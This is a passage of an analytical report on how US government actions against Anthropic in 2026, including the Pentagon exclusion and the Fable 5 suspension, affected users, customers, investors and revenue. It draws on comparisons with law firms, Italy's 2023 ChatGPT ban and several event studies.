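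Suing therefore brought relief about as quickly as settling did, but neither group could be sure that the matter was over. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals against the four firms that had won, then changed its mind almost at once (Brown, 2026, *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*). According to ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements*, a government lawyer admitted in court in May 2025 that he knew of no written agreements with the firms that settled beyond what press releases had described. If nobody had written down the terms, those firms would have had little protection against further demands.

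The best figures on what happened next come from the legal writer David Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*, which used SurePoint data to compare the number of lawyers at 14 affected firms on 1 March and 8 September 2025. The firms were the nine that settled, the four that sued, and Covington & Burling, which Trump had targeted in a memorandum and which did neither. The five that hadn't settled shrank by an average of 2.8%, against 1.7% for the 100 largest American firms, according to Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025). That gap is 11 people at a firm of 1,000 lawyers, and a single team leaving one of the five firms could account for much of it. Lat thought the deals had not fundamentally changed any firm's path.

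Paul Weiss lost far more people over a longer period. More than 260 lawyers left in the year after its deal, 70% more than in the year before, and its hiring fell by about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*. Most were associates (more junior lawyers), whose departures rose from 128 to 224. But the comparison is only with the firm's own past, so the increase could partly reflect better job offers across the industry. Lawyers who leave also rarely say publicly that they objected to a deal.

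Clients were divided over the settlements. Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients* reported that Morgan Stanley's chief lawyer, after meeting Latham & Watkins, which had settled, made clear that the bank wanted to work with firms that hadn't signed agreements. The consultant Peter Zeughauser told the ABA Journal that clients want their lawyers to have "healthy working relationships with the government". Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* reported that he also thought the settling firms had given in partly to their highest-earning partners and to Trump supporters among their biggest clients. If he is right, a court victory wouldn't have solved these firms' main problem, because nervous clients could still have left after a judge blocked the order.

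The eight later settlements look like deterrence by example, but other factors make this uncertain. Several firms had direct reasons to settle because they were facing federal investigations or expected an order of their own. Paul Weiss's deal had also shown them roughly what a settlement would require.

Most large law firms neither sued nor settled, and they are the closest equivalent to rival AI developers watching Anthropic. Some seem to have become more cautious. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center, a charity, told a court that large firms the charity usually worked with had stopped taking new cases because of "messaging" from the White House. The charity had an interest in saying so, but it was describing specific partners that had stopped helping, which is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything in the Anthropic litigation.

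### Share prices after a president's attack

Researchers can study listed companies in larger numbers. An event study uses the wider market to estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, and attributes any difference to the news.

Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2018), in *Stock Market Reactions to Presidential Statements*, applied this method to Trump's tweets about listed companies between his election in November 2016 and July 2017. They found 34 events involving 19 companies, but Trump criticised the company in only eight. On average, shares moved 0.64% in the direction of the tweet that day, up after praise and down after criticism. The effect was 1.14% before he took office and indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The movement also seemed to reverse within about five trading days. At that rate, a $50 billion company would lose $320 million in market value on the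 day of an attack and probably regain it within a week. The journal version, *Do Investors Care About Presidential Company-Specific Tweets?* (Ge, Kurov and Wolfe, 2019), extended the period to December 2017 and reported only "some evidence" of a reversal.

Attacks may do more damage than these averages suggest. *Under his thumb* (Brans and Scholtens, 2020) examined 100 tweets over two years and found no significant effect overall, but shares fell 0.37% on the day of a negative tweet and another 0.71% the next day. The study excluded one extreme case, in which Twitter's own shares dropped by almost 20%. It followed prices for only two days, so it couldn't show whether the losses lasted. *Social media high-frequency trading and market making after-hours* (Scharnowski, 2026) measured prices by the second and found that Trump's first-term tweets had no average effect on the direction of prices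 after two seconds, although they briefly made prices more volatile.

All these studies measure reactions to statements. Investors could reasonably ignore a hostile tweet if they expected no action to follow, whereas an exclusion or an export order takes away sales. The results are therefore a better guide to the effects of Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February than to those of the measures that followed.

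### Political risk, investment and hiring

A threat could also change what a company does long before any order arrives. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, measured companies' concern about political risk by analysing 178,173 conference calls in which American listed companies discussed their results with investors. Their program counted how often two-word phrases typical of political writing, such as "the constitution", appeared near words like "risk" or "uncertainty". They divided this count by the length of the call to give each company a political risk score for that quarter.

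Companies with higher scores were more cautious. The comparison below is with companies that scored one standard deviation lower, which is a typical difference.

| Outcome | Difference at the riskier company |
|---|---|
| Investment rate | 0.159 percentage points lower |
| Growth in number of employees | 0.769 percentage points lower |
| Spending on lobbying | 18.6% higher |
| Political donations | 8.7% higher |

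The difference in investment is small, about 1.4% of the average rate, but the difference in hiring is about 11.5% of average growth. Large companies accounted for most of the donations, while smaller ones cut jobs and investment more sharply. About 92% of the variation in scores came from differences between individual companies and their changes over time, and only a small part from national politics or industry-wide conditions. Some of that company-level variation could be measurement error, but it fits the idea that managers worry less about politics in general than about officials taking an interest in their own firm.

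Hassan and colleagues do not claim that political risk caused these differences. A company in trouble might both cut jobs and talk more about politics. The results held after they accounted for recent performance, but they had no natural experiment to settle the question. Nearly 170 S&P 500 companies mentioned executive orders in their annual reports in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Firms Flag Executive Order Risks Under Trump* (2026).

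These results may apply only loosely to AI developers. Like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, two of the companies Trump tweeted about, Anthropic sold to the government and could lose contracts. But its shares were not listed in February or June 2026, so there was no stock price from which to judge investors' reactions. Frontier developers also grow so fast that a slowdown of 0.8 percentage points in hiring would be impossible to notice. They are also more exposed to a sudden order. Toyota kept selling cars after Trump threatened it with a border tax in 2017, whereas Fable 5 became unavailable worldwide in an evening.

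If the findings on large companies carry over, frontier developers are likely to respond to political risk mainly by lobbying and donating more, while smaller AI firms are likely to respond mainly by hiring less. Public disclosures can show whether the developers' lobbying rose after February 2026.

### Quick settlements and long fights

ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek in South Korea, Grok in South-East Asia and Fable 5 were all available again within eleven weeks. In each case the government objected at least partly to something the company could change in its product without giving up a principle it had publicly defended. The regulators also accepted incomplete fixes. DeepSeek adopted only some of the recommendations, and Anthropic's new classifier blocked one known jailbreak but did not rule out others.

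Xiaomi and Anthropic both went to court over designations that they could not have removed by changing a product. Xiaomi would still have been a Chinese technology company. Anthropic could have accepted the "any lawful use" term, but it would have had to give up limits that its chief executive had just defended in public. In both cases a court could also act within weeks, which makes suing more attractive because the company doesn't have to bear the full penalty while it waits.

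Two cases don't fit this pattern. The Garante's complaint against DeepSeek was about data handling, much like the Korean one, yet DeepSeek refused to recognise the Garante's authority instead of fixing the problem. The law firms received similar threats and had access to the same courts, but some sued and others settled. So the nature of the complaint can't fully explain how a company responds. The response also depends on how much the company needs that market and what its clients and partners will put up with.

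Even without the exceptions, six cases prove very little. Suppose a feature had nothing to do with the outcome and each case had a 50% chance of having it. It would still separate the four quick settlements perfectly from the two court fights 1 time in 32. The cases can differ in at least ten features, such as the country, the type of law, the company's size or the amount of notice. With ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one separates the cases perfectly is about 27%.

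Like the court briefs, the comparison also leaves out companies that gave way quietly. If such concessions are common, the comparison is missing the quickest settlements, and companies give way more often than the known cases suggest.

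## Natural experiments: what users did when a model was withdrawn

When a government takes a chatbot off the market, its users lose access without choosing to, which makes the withdrawal useful to economists. It is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, and researchers compare the two groups.

### How the comparison works

Suppose programmers who use a certain model finish 20 tasks a week before a government bans it and 17 a week during the ban. Over the same weeks, similar programmers who never used the model go from 18 tasks to 16, perhaps because of a public holiday. Subtracting their drop of two tasks from the users' drop of three gives a difference-in-differences estimate that the ban reduced its users' output by one task a week.

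The two groups needn't start at the same level, but the method assumes that without the ban they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier weeks. They may also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for periods when neither group's access changed. The result should be close to zero.

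### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applied this method to the suspension of Fable 5. The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To change a project, a programmer submits a contribution (a "pull request"), which someone then merges or rejects. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line to each contribution naming the model that helped write it.

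Hua found 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one contribution during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, in the same weeks and never used Fable 5. The table covers the 297 developers over four periods. The share naming Fable 5 covers only contributions that credit Claude, while the other two columns cover everything these developers submitted.

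| Period (2026) | Fable 5 | Share naming Fable 5 | Contributions per developer per day | Merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | None | 4.8 | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% | About 10 | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% | 5.0 | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% | 5.2 | 90.5% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of contributions crediting Claude named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Yet the switch made little difference to how much work developers completed. Hua's main estimate is that access to Fable 5 raised the share of contributions merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a gain of about four contributions in every hundred.

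The placebo test compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, since nobody had the model in either period. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That could easily be chance, but it is larger than the main estimate, so this method can't reliably detect small effects.

Hua tried many variations, and only the one that counted all contributions and gave each developer equal weight showed a statistically significant gain. In that version, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). A typical developer may have gained a little more than the busiest ones, although one significant result among so many tests is weak evidence. Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), which supports the finding that a better test score didn't lead to more merged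 work.

The daily counts are harder to interpret. Hua reports 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 contributions per developer per day for the three longer periods, which suggests that developers did not slow down overall during the suspension. But Hua's totals imply almost 10 a day while Fable 5 was first available. Much of that difference must come from how Hua chose the group and the dates, because Hua included only developers who were active in those three days, all of which were weekdays. Some developers may also have done more because they had a powerful new model to try.

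### What a ban on one model costs

The suspension seems to have been a modest inconvenience for this group. They had a close substitute from the same company in the same tool and kept working. A government considering a similar order could reasonably expect little disruption to ordinary programming.

It is less certain that they stayed with Anthropic. Hua could identify a model only if the contribution credited Claude, so a developer who switched to OpenAI's programming tool would not have been counted in the 74.6% figure. The best indirect evidence is that the 297 credited Claude in 16.5% of their contributions in the release days and 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5 came out. This suggests they probably went back to their earlier habits instead of leaving Anthropic in large numbers.

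A company therefore loses less from an order against its newest model if customers can fall back on a good older one, which makes the loss L in the deterrence arithmetic smaller. The Pentagon's exclusion, however, covered every Claude model, so an affected contractor had to find another supplier.

### Why so few went back

Two weeks after the ban ended, most of the earlier use of Fable 5 had not returned. The 26.9% figure somewhat exaggerates the drop because one developer, who made more than a quarter of the group's Claude contributions in July, used a custom signature that credited Claude without naming a model. Excluding that developer's contributions raises the share naming Fable 5 to about 37%, still less than half its earlier level.

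If developers stayed away because they feared another sudden shutdown, the government's action did lasting damage to the product. But several other things changed at the same time:

- Until 7 July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. For anyone who used the full allowance, this alone could account for much of the fall from 82%.
- After that, Anthropic planned to charge extra for the model. It later extended subscribers' access through 12 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so the charges can have affected only the last three days of Hua's final period. Some users may have cut back earlier because they expected to pay.
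- The new classifier sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Within days, users were complaining that Fable 5 had become more restrictive.
- Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and some developers may have been trying it out.

The 82.3% was also unusually high because Hua had selected people who tried Fable 5 in its first three days. Some of them would probably have lost interest even without a ban. Others may have found during the suspension that Opus 4.8 was good enough, and Hua's results suggest that it was for most of their work.

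People did use Fable 5 later in the summer, though not necessarily the same people as before. Hua collected contributions naming either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays from 8 July to 19 August, and more than a third named Fable 5. This suggests that the shutdown did not permanently frighten programmers away, though part of that share may reflect people leaving Opus 4.8 for Opus 5, which came out on 24 July.

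### What the merge rate misses

A merge is weak evidence that code is good. In a sample of 2,019 contributions, submitters merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. So a merge mostly meant that the submitter was satisfied with the code. More than 90% of contributions also succeeded in every period, which left little room for a stronger model to improve the rate. The share merged within an hour had more room to rise but didn't change with access to Fable 5 either, although the interval was wide (−5.8 to +5.8 points).

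The study has no direct measure of quality. Hua counted how often developers later reversed a merged change, but this happened only 17 times in 5,878 merges. Hua also could not tell how long each task took or how hard it was. The merge rate would be the same even if Fable 5 let someone finish a task in one hour instead of three.

Hua also couldn't separate ordinary programming from security work, which was at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5. A specialist searching for vulnerabilities might therefore have lost far more than these averages suggest.

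The data also cover only public projects on GitHub, not companies' private code. Only about 1% of the merged Claude Code contributions in those projects name the model in their descriptions. Hua found that developers merged contributions that name the model about as often as the rest, which is some evidence that they aren't unusual.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 order cut people off from the leading chatbot when they had few alternatives. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude had not yet launched in Europe. Italians could still use Bing's chatbot and GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code.

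*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both studied programmers but reached different conclusions. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined financial analysts and share prices. All three used difference-in-differences or a close variant.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues | Bertomeu and colleagues |
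|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | Over 36,000 GitHub users | 88,022 GitHub users | 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms |
| Comparison | Italy with Austria, France and Spain | Italy with France and Portugal | Analysts in Italy with analysts abroad covering the same firm |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | January to March, then the ban |
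| Overall effect | No clear change in output | Output down 6.4% | Likelihood of issuing a forecast down 10.9% |
| Least experienced | Daily chance of any output up 8–9% | Output down 15.2% | Not reported |

The two studies of programmers contradict each other on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving inexperienced users faulty code that they struggled to correct, so they did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues think beginners depended on ChatGPT, and found that these users hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it returned.

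The difference in the studies' length doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found that overall output had already fallen by 7.9% in the first week. They also defined beginners more narrowly, as the newest quarter of accounts, while Kreitmeir and Raschky used roughly the newest half. The rise in beginners' output that Kreitmeir and Raschky found was only weakly significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes, though a rise in how often projects accepted beginners' changes held up. The longer study is probably the better guide to a month-long ban, but the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

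*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which the 2024 paper replaced, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. That figure should carry little weight. It covers only new software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and just 2.4% of those users made a release on a given day. Broader measures of output showed no clear fall.

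Many Italians tried to get around the block. On the first working day of the block, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore measured the effect of a ban that some people could evade, and a complete ban might have had a larger one.

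Nobody could reach Fable 5 with a VPN, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. The Italian experience suggests that if the company had blocked only foreign locations, many foreign users would have been looking for a way in by the next working day. An export order that relies on location checks would disrupt American users much less than a full shutdown, but it would do less to keep a model from determined foreigners.

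The effects on financial analysts were clearer. Bertomeu and colleagues used the country codes of office telephone numbers to identify analysts in Italy, then compared them with analysts abroad who covered the same firms. Those in Italy issued 0.29 fewer forecasts per firm each month. Because both groups covered the same firms, news about those firms couldn't explain the difference.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found larger effects among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. Different national holidays could produce the gap described above, but they wouldn't explain this pattern. Software for detecting AI-written text also indicated that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate.

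The 2023 paper also found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms, after comparison with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian market as a whole didn't react. Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly explain a gap that large, and the shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI. If so, the order affected companies it didn't name, mainly by changing what investors expected the government to do next.

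Hua's results and the Italian ones are compatible if the effect of losing a model depends more on the available substitutes than on the model's quality. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than Fable 5, yet Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell measurably when Italians lost it, while Hua found no measurable fall when developers moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because one study counted activity and the other mainly measured how often developers merged their work. Programmers also rely on AI much more now than in 2023, so losing every comparable model at once would probably hurt them far more than the Italian figures suggest.

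## Market and financial data: customers, contractors and investors

Programmers who lost Fable 5 in June mostly carried on with an older Claude model, so the suspension gave them little reason to leave Anthropic. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gave contractors a stronger reason, because staying put their own government work at risk. But it also brought Claude a lot of publicity. Whether Anthropic gained or lost depends on how consumers, businesses and investors reacted, and the evidence is much better for consumers than for businesses.

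### A rush of downloads

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how often people install, open and delete phone apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by its analyst Lee (2026), gives figures for the days around the exclusion. The table shows the change from the day before in the United States, and a dash means Lee gives no figure.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March | Average daily change over the previous 30 days |
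|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | +2% |
| ChatGPT removals | – | +295% | – | +9% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | – |
| Claude revenue from in-app subscriptions | +28% | +25% | – | – |

Claude's downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday. It rose from 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January to first on 28 February, and was still first on 3 March. On Monday 2 March it overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

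The jump in removals means that people deleted ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. The 9% baseline is misleading, because removals that rose by 9% every day would multiply by 13 in a month. The average must mostly reflect ordinary ups and downs. If removals go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the daily changes are +50% and −33%, which average about 8% although nothing has changed overall. Lee also makes a more useful comparison, in which average daily removals from 28 February to 3 March were about three times their level in the previous 30 days.

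Even so, ChatGPT kept nearly all its users. Its daily US audience was only 2% smaller than the week before, so much of the weekend fall in the table was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's audience at 250.5 million people a day worldwide, which would give Claude roughly 4 million. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

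One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday, but posting a review takes little effort, and a user can do it without giving up the app. Subscriptions are better evidence of commitment, and Claude's subscription revenue rose by 60% in two days. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by releasing a tool that imports what another chatbot has stored about a user.

The order of events suggests that people were responding to the companies at least as much as to the government. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday, and Trump posted his order late on Friday afternoon, so part of Friday's increase in downloads came before any punishment. Removals of ChatGPT jumped on Saturday, after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* attributed the damage to ChatGPT's reputation to that deal. The removal figures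 therefore mainly reflect how consumers reacted to OpenAI's deal, and they don't show how consumers would have reacted if the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic without signing with another company.

Lee's data end on 3 March, so they show a surge lasting several days but can't show how many of the new users were still opening Claude in April.

### Businesses and contractors

Businesses rarely announce when they change software suppliers, and a military contractor had good reason to do it quietly. The customers known to have dropped Claude are mostly government bodies. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that the State and Treasury departments said in early March they would stop using Claude. They were obeying Trump's order, so their decision shows little about what customers with a free choice would do.

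Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if it loses access to one of them, for example in a future dispute with OpenAI. A private company worried about another overnight shutdown could sensibly keep Claude and use other suppliers' models alongside it.

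Anthropic warned in its October share-offering filing that the Pentagon dispute could also lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A customer might, for example, want the right to cancel if the government restricts a model. The warning describes what could happen, so it is weak evidence that many customers have asked for such terms.

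Anthropic put government agencies at less than 1% of its annual revenue in a prospectus that Reuters saw, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This figure conflicts with Bove's claim in July, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), that the company still relied heavily on federal contracts.

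Losing contractors' business could hurt Anthropic much more than losing the government's. Suppose companies with military contracts account for 20% of Anthropic's sales, and the exclusion drives away a tenth of that business. Anthropic then loses 2% of its revenue, at least twice what it earned from the government directly. Hegseth's original announcement put the whole 20% at risk, while the narrower version that government lawyers later described threatened only the part connected with Pentagon work. The courts' decisions about the reach of the ban were therefore probably worth far more to Anthropic than the Pentagon contract.

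Even a company that doesn't use Claude can be affected by the dispute. MLex's *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry* pointed to the business connections between AI companies, which can spread one company's risk to others. The same cloud provider may sell Claude, own part of Anthropic and work for the Pentagon.

To test whether customers with government business left Anthropic faster than other customers did, researchers would need separate sales figures for the two groups, which the company has no obvious reason to publish.

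At least one large public customer chose to work more closely with Anthropic. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported a partnership between California and the company on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Governor Gavin Newsom wanted California to become the country's testing ground for AI in government. He is also a prominent opponent of Trump, and Anthropic has its headquarters in his state, so his decision is a poor guide to what an ordinary business would do. Bove reported that federal agencies were among the more than 100 organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Parts of the federal government therefore still wanted Anthropic's best model four months after the president told all agencies to stop using its products.

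### Investors from March to November

Anthropic's investors disagreed about the dispute from the start. Mathews interviewed six of them in the first week of March. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but disliked seeing national-security matters argued in public. He expected little financial harm from losing "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the publicity would make the dispute a "net positive".

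Six people out of roughly 270 investors are a small sample, and the largest investors mattered more. Amazon's Andy Jassy met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. The investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other shareholders to look for a solution. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and could easily replace that money. 1789's political connections may also have made it unusually reluctant to back a company the president was attacking.

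Other investors kept buying. A February funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and a May round valued it at $965 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* had argued in March that the financing behind such valuations was collapsing, partly because cloud companies were investing in AI developers that then spent the money on the cloud companies' services. The forecast was wrong about Anthropic, but this circular spending is a fair reason not to treat a private funding round as an independent estimate of a company's worth.

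The June suspension came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor observed that it is hard to float a company worth nearly $1 trillion when one of its key products isn't on the market. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about four times its February valuation.

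A high price can still include a large discount for political risk. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance that the government would eventually halve Anthropic's value. They would pay 5% less than they otherwise would, so without the risk the company would have been worth $1.58 trillion. The discount of about $79 billion would nearly equal the $81 billion the offering raised, yet nobody could detect it from the price alone. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald called the valuation "too rich for our tastes", but he mentioned doubts about competition and market size, not the government.

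Researchers can do better now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. If the D.C. Circuit announces whether it will rehear the Pentagon case, an event study could estimate how much the news moved Anthropic's share price. A 2% move would suggest that investors valued the news at about $30 billion.

Shareholders who want Anthropic to compromise have little power to make it do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which would put some pressure on the company through its share price.

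### Forecast losses and actual revenue

When Anthropic asked the courts for help in March, its executives warned that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Its sales then grew faster than before. The table takes first-quarter revenue from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and the third-quarter figure from a securities filing of 2 November. The second-quarter figure is calculated from the growth rates.

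| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Main government actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | – | Exclusion; Judge Lin blocks most of the measures |
| April to June | About $11.6 billion | 144% | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July to September | $17 billion | 47% | Controls already lifted; courts issue conflicting rulings |

Third-quarter revenue was 12 times the $1.4 billion that Anthropic earned in the same quarter of 2025, so the government did not cripple the company, at least with most of the February measures blocked. Anthropic could still have lost billions, as its executives predicted. If the exclusion cost it 5% of its sales, for example, it would otherwise have earned $17.9 billion in the third quarter. The loss would be $0.9 billion in that quarter, or about $3.6 billion a year.

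The exclusion might equally have increased sales by making Claude better known, but Anthropic's faster growth afterwards can't be credited to the dispute. Its annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. Sales were already climbing steeply before February, from the equivalent of $5.6 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. The spring also brought Mythos and a general rush by businesses to adopt AI.

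The slowdown in the third quarter is just as ambiguous. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but here the increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Some customers may have feared another shutdown. Others may have tried competitors' new models, or wanted more of Claude than Anthropic had the computing power to supply, a problem Particle News had noted in June. The cause is also hard to identify from the timing, because the suspension took place in the quarter with faster growth.

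Another problem with the June order is that Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers can't come to depend on a product in that time enough to affect a whole company's revenue. Anthropic could therefore have lost a lot of future business from Fable 5 without any visible drop in its past sales.

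### The warnings in the share-offering filing

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages described risks, according to Nolan, and several of those risks concerned the government.

On the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes this wording from a version of the text that Reuters had already seen. The company also warned that the government could again impose export controls like those of June. It said such actions could damage its reputation however they ended.

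*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry among its open disputes with Washington and said it might be treated worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. An Axios extract in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the company's fear of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its positions on AI safety. Anthropic still told investors that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups.

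American companies have a strong reason to make such warnings as broad as possible. Investors who lose money can sue if a company left an important risk out of its registration statement, but they have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialised. SpaceX also warned in its filing that worse relations with government agencies could harm its business, although it had not been excluded from Pentagon contracts. The number of warnings in Anthropic's filing is therefore poor evidence of how likely those events are.

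Seven months after the exclusion, Anthropic still wrote that it "may experience" material losses. This wording suggests that it hadn't identified a material loss by then, because US courts have let investors sue companies for describing a known loss as merely possible. But a loss of $100 million might not count as material for a company this size, and Anthropic would have had trouble identifying customers who stayed away without saying why.

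The filing also shows why a sudden order could hurt Anthropic more than its small government revenue suggests. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company had committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic would still owe those payments while a model was offline. It was able to afford a 19-day suspension of one new model, but it might not be able to afford a long suspension of all its models. That possibility gives the government leverage even when it takes no action.

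### Buyers outside the United States

Foreign companies that build their work around Claude have to trust the US government as well as Anthropic, and they had particular reason to worry about the June order because Lutnick aimed it at foreign customers. Whitford (2026), in *US designation against Anthropic could undermine global strategy*, reported on 6 March that critics of the Pentagon's exclusion were already warning that it undermined the White House's plan to sell American AI around the world.

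Switching to ChatGPT wouldn't solve this problem, since the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same letter. A buyer who wants to escape US control needs either a foreign supplier or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues for open weights on the grounds that a supplier can't withdraw a model the customer already holds, but it notes that the leading open models come mostly from China. A European ministry could run one without fearing that Beijing would switch it off, but it would have to trust how a Chinese company trained it and probably accept a weaker model than Fable 5.

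There is little public evidence that foreign governments or companies left American suppliers because of the June order. Anthropic's revenue makes a mass departure unlikely. If foreign customers had provided 40% of its sales in the second quarter and half of that business had disappeared in the third, sales to everyone else would have had to more than double in three months to bring the total to $17 billion. Anthropic's total sales grew that fast in the spring, so this is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for other sales to surge just as foreign customers left.

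Revenue can't show a more cautious response, such as a bank in Frankfurt continuing to pay for Claude while testing an open model as a backup. Government tenders would be more useful because they make buyers' requirements public. If, after June, more foreign governments began asking for models they could run themselves, or for suppliers outside US jurisdiction, that would be much stronger evidence that the order had changed their plans.

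## Company conduct and inside accounts: how developers and their staff responded

The most direct evidence of whether Anthropic's punishment changed its rivals' behaviour is in developers' contracts, their promises to officials, the reasons they published for their decisions, and their employees' public objections. Most of these records come from people arguing for a position, but revenue figures can't show whether a company acted out of fear.

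### What Anthropic refused and what it promised

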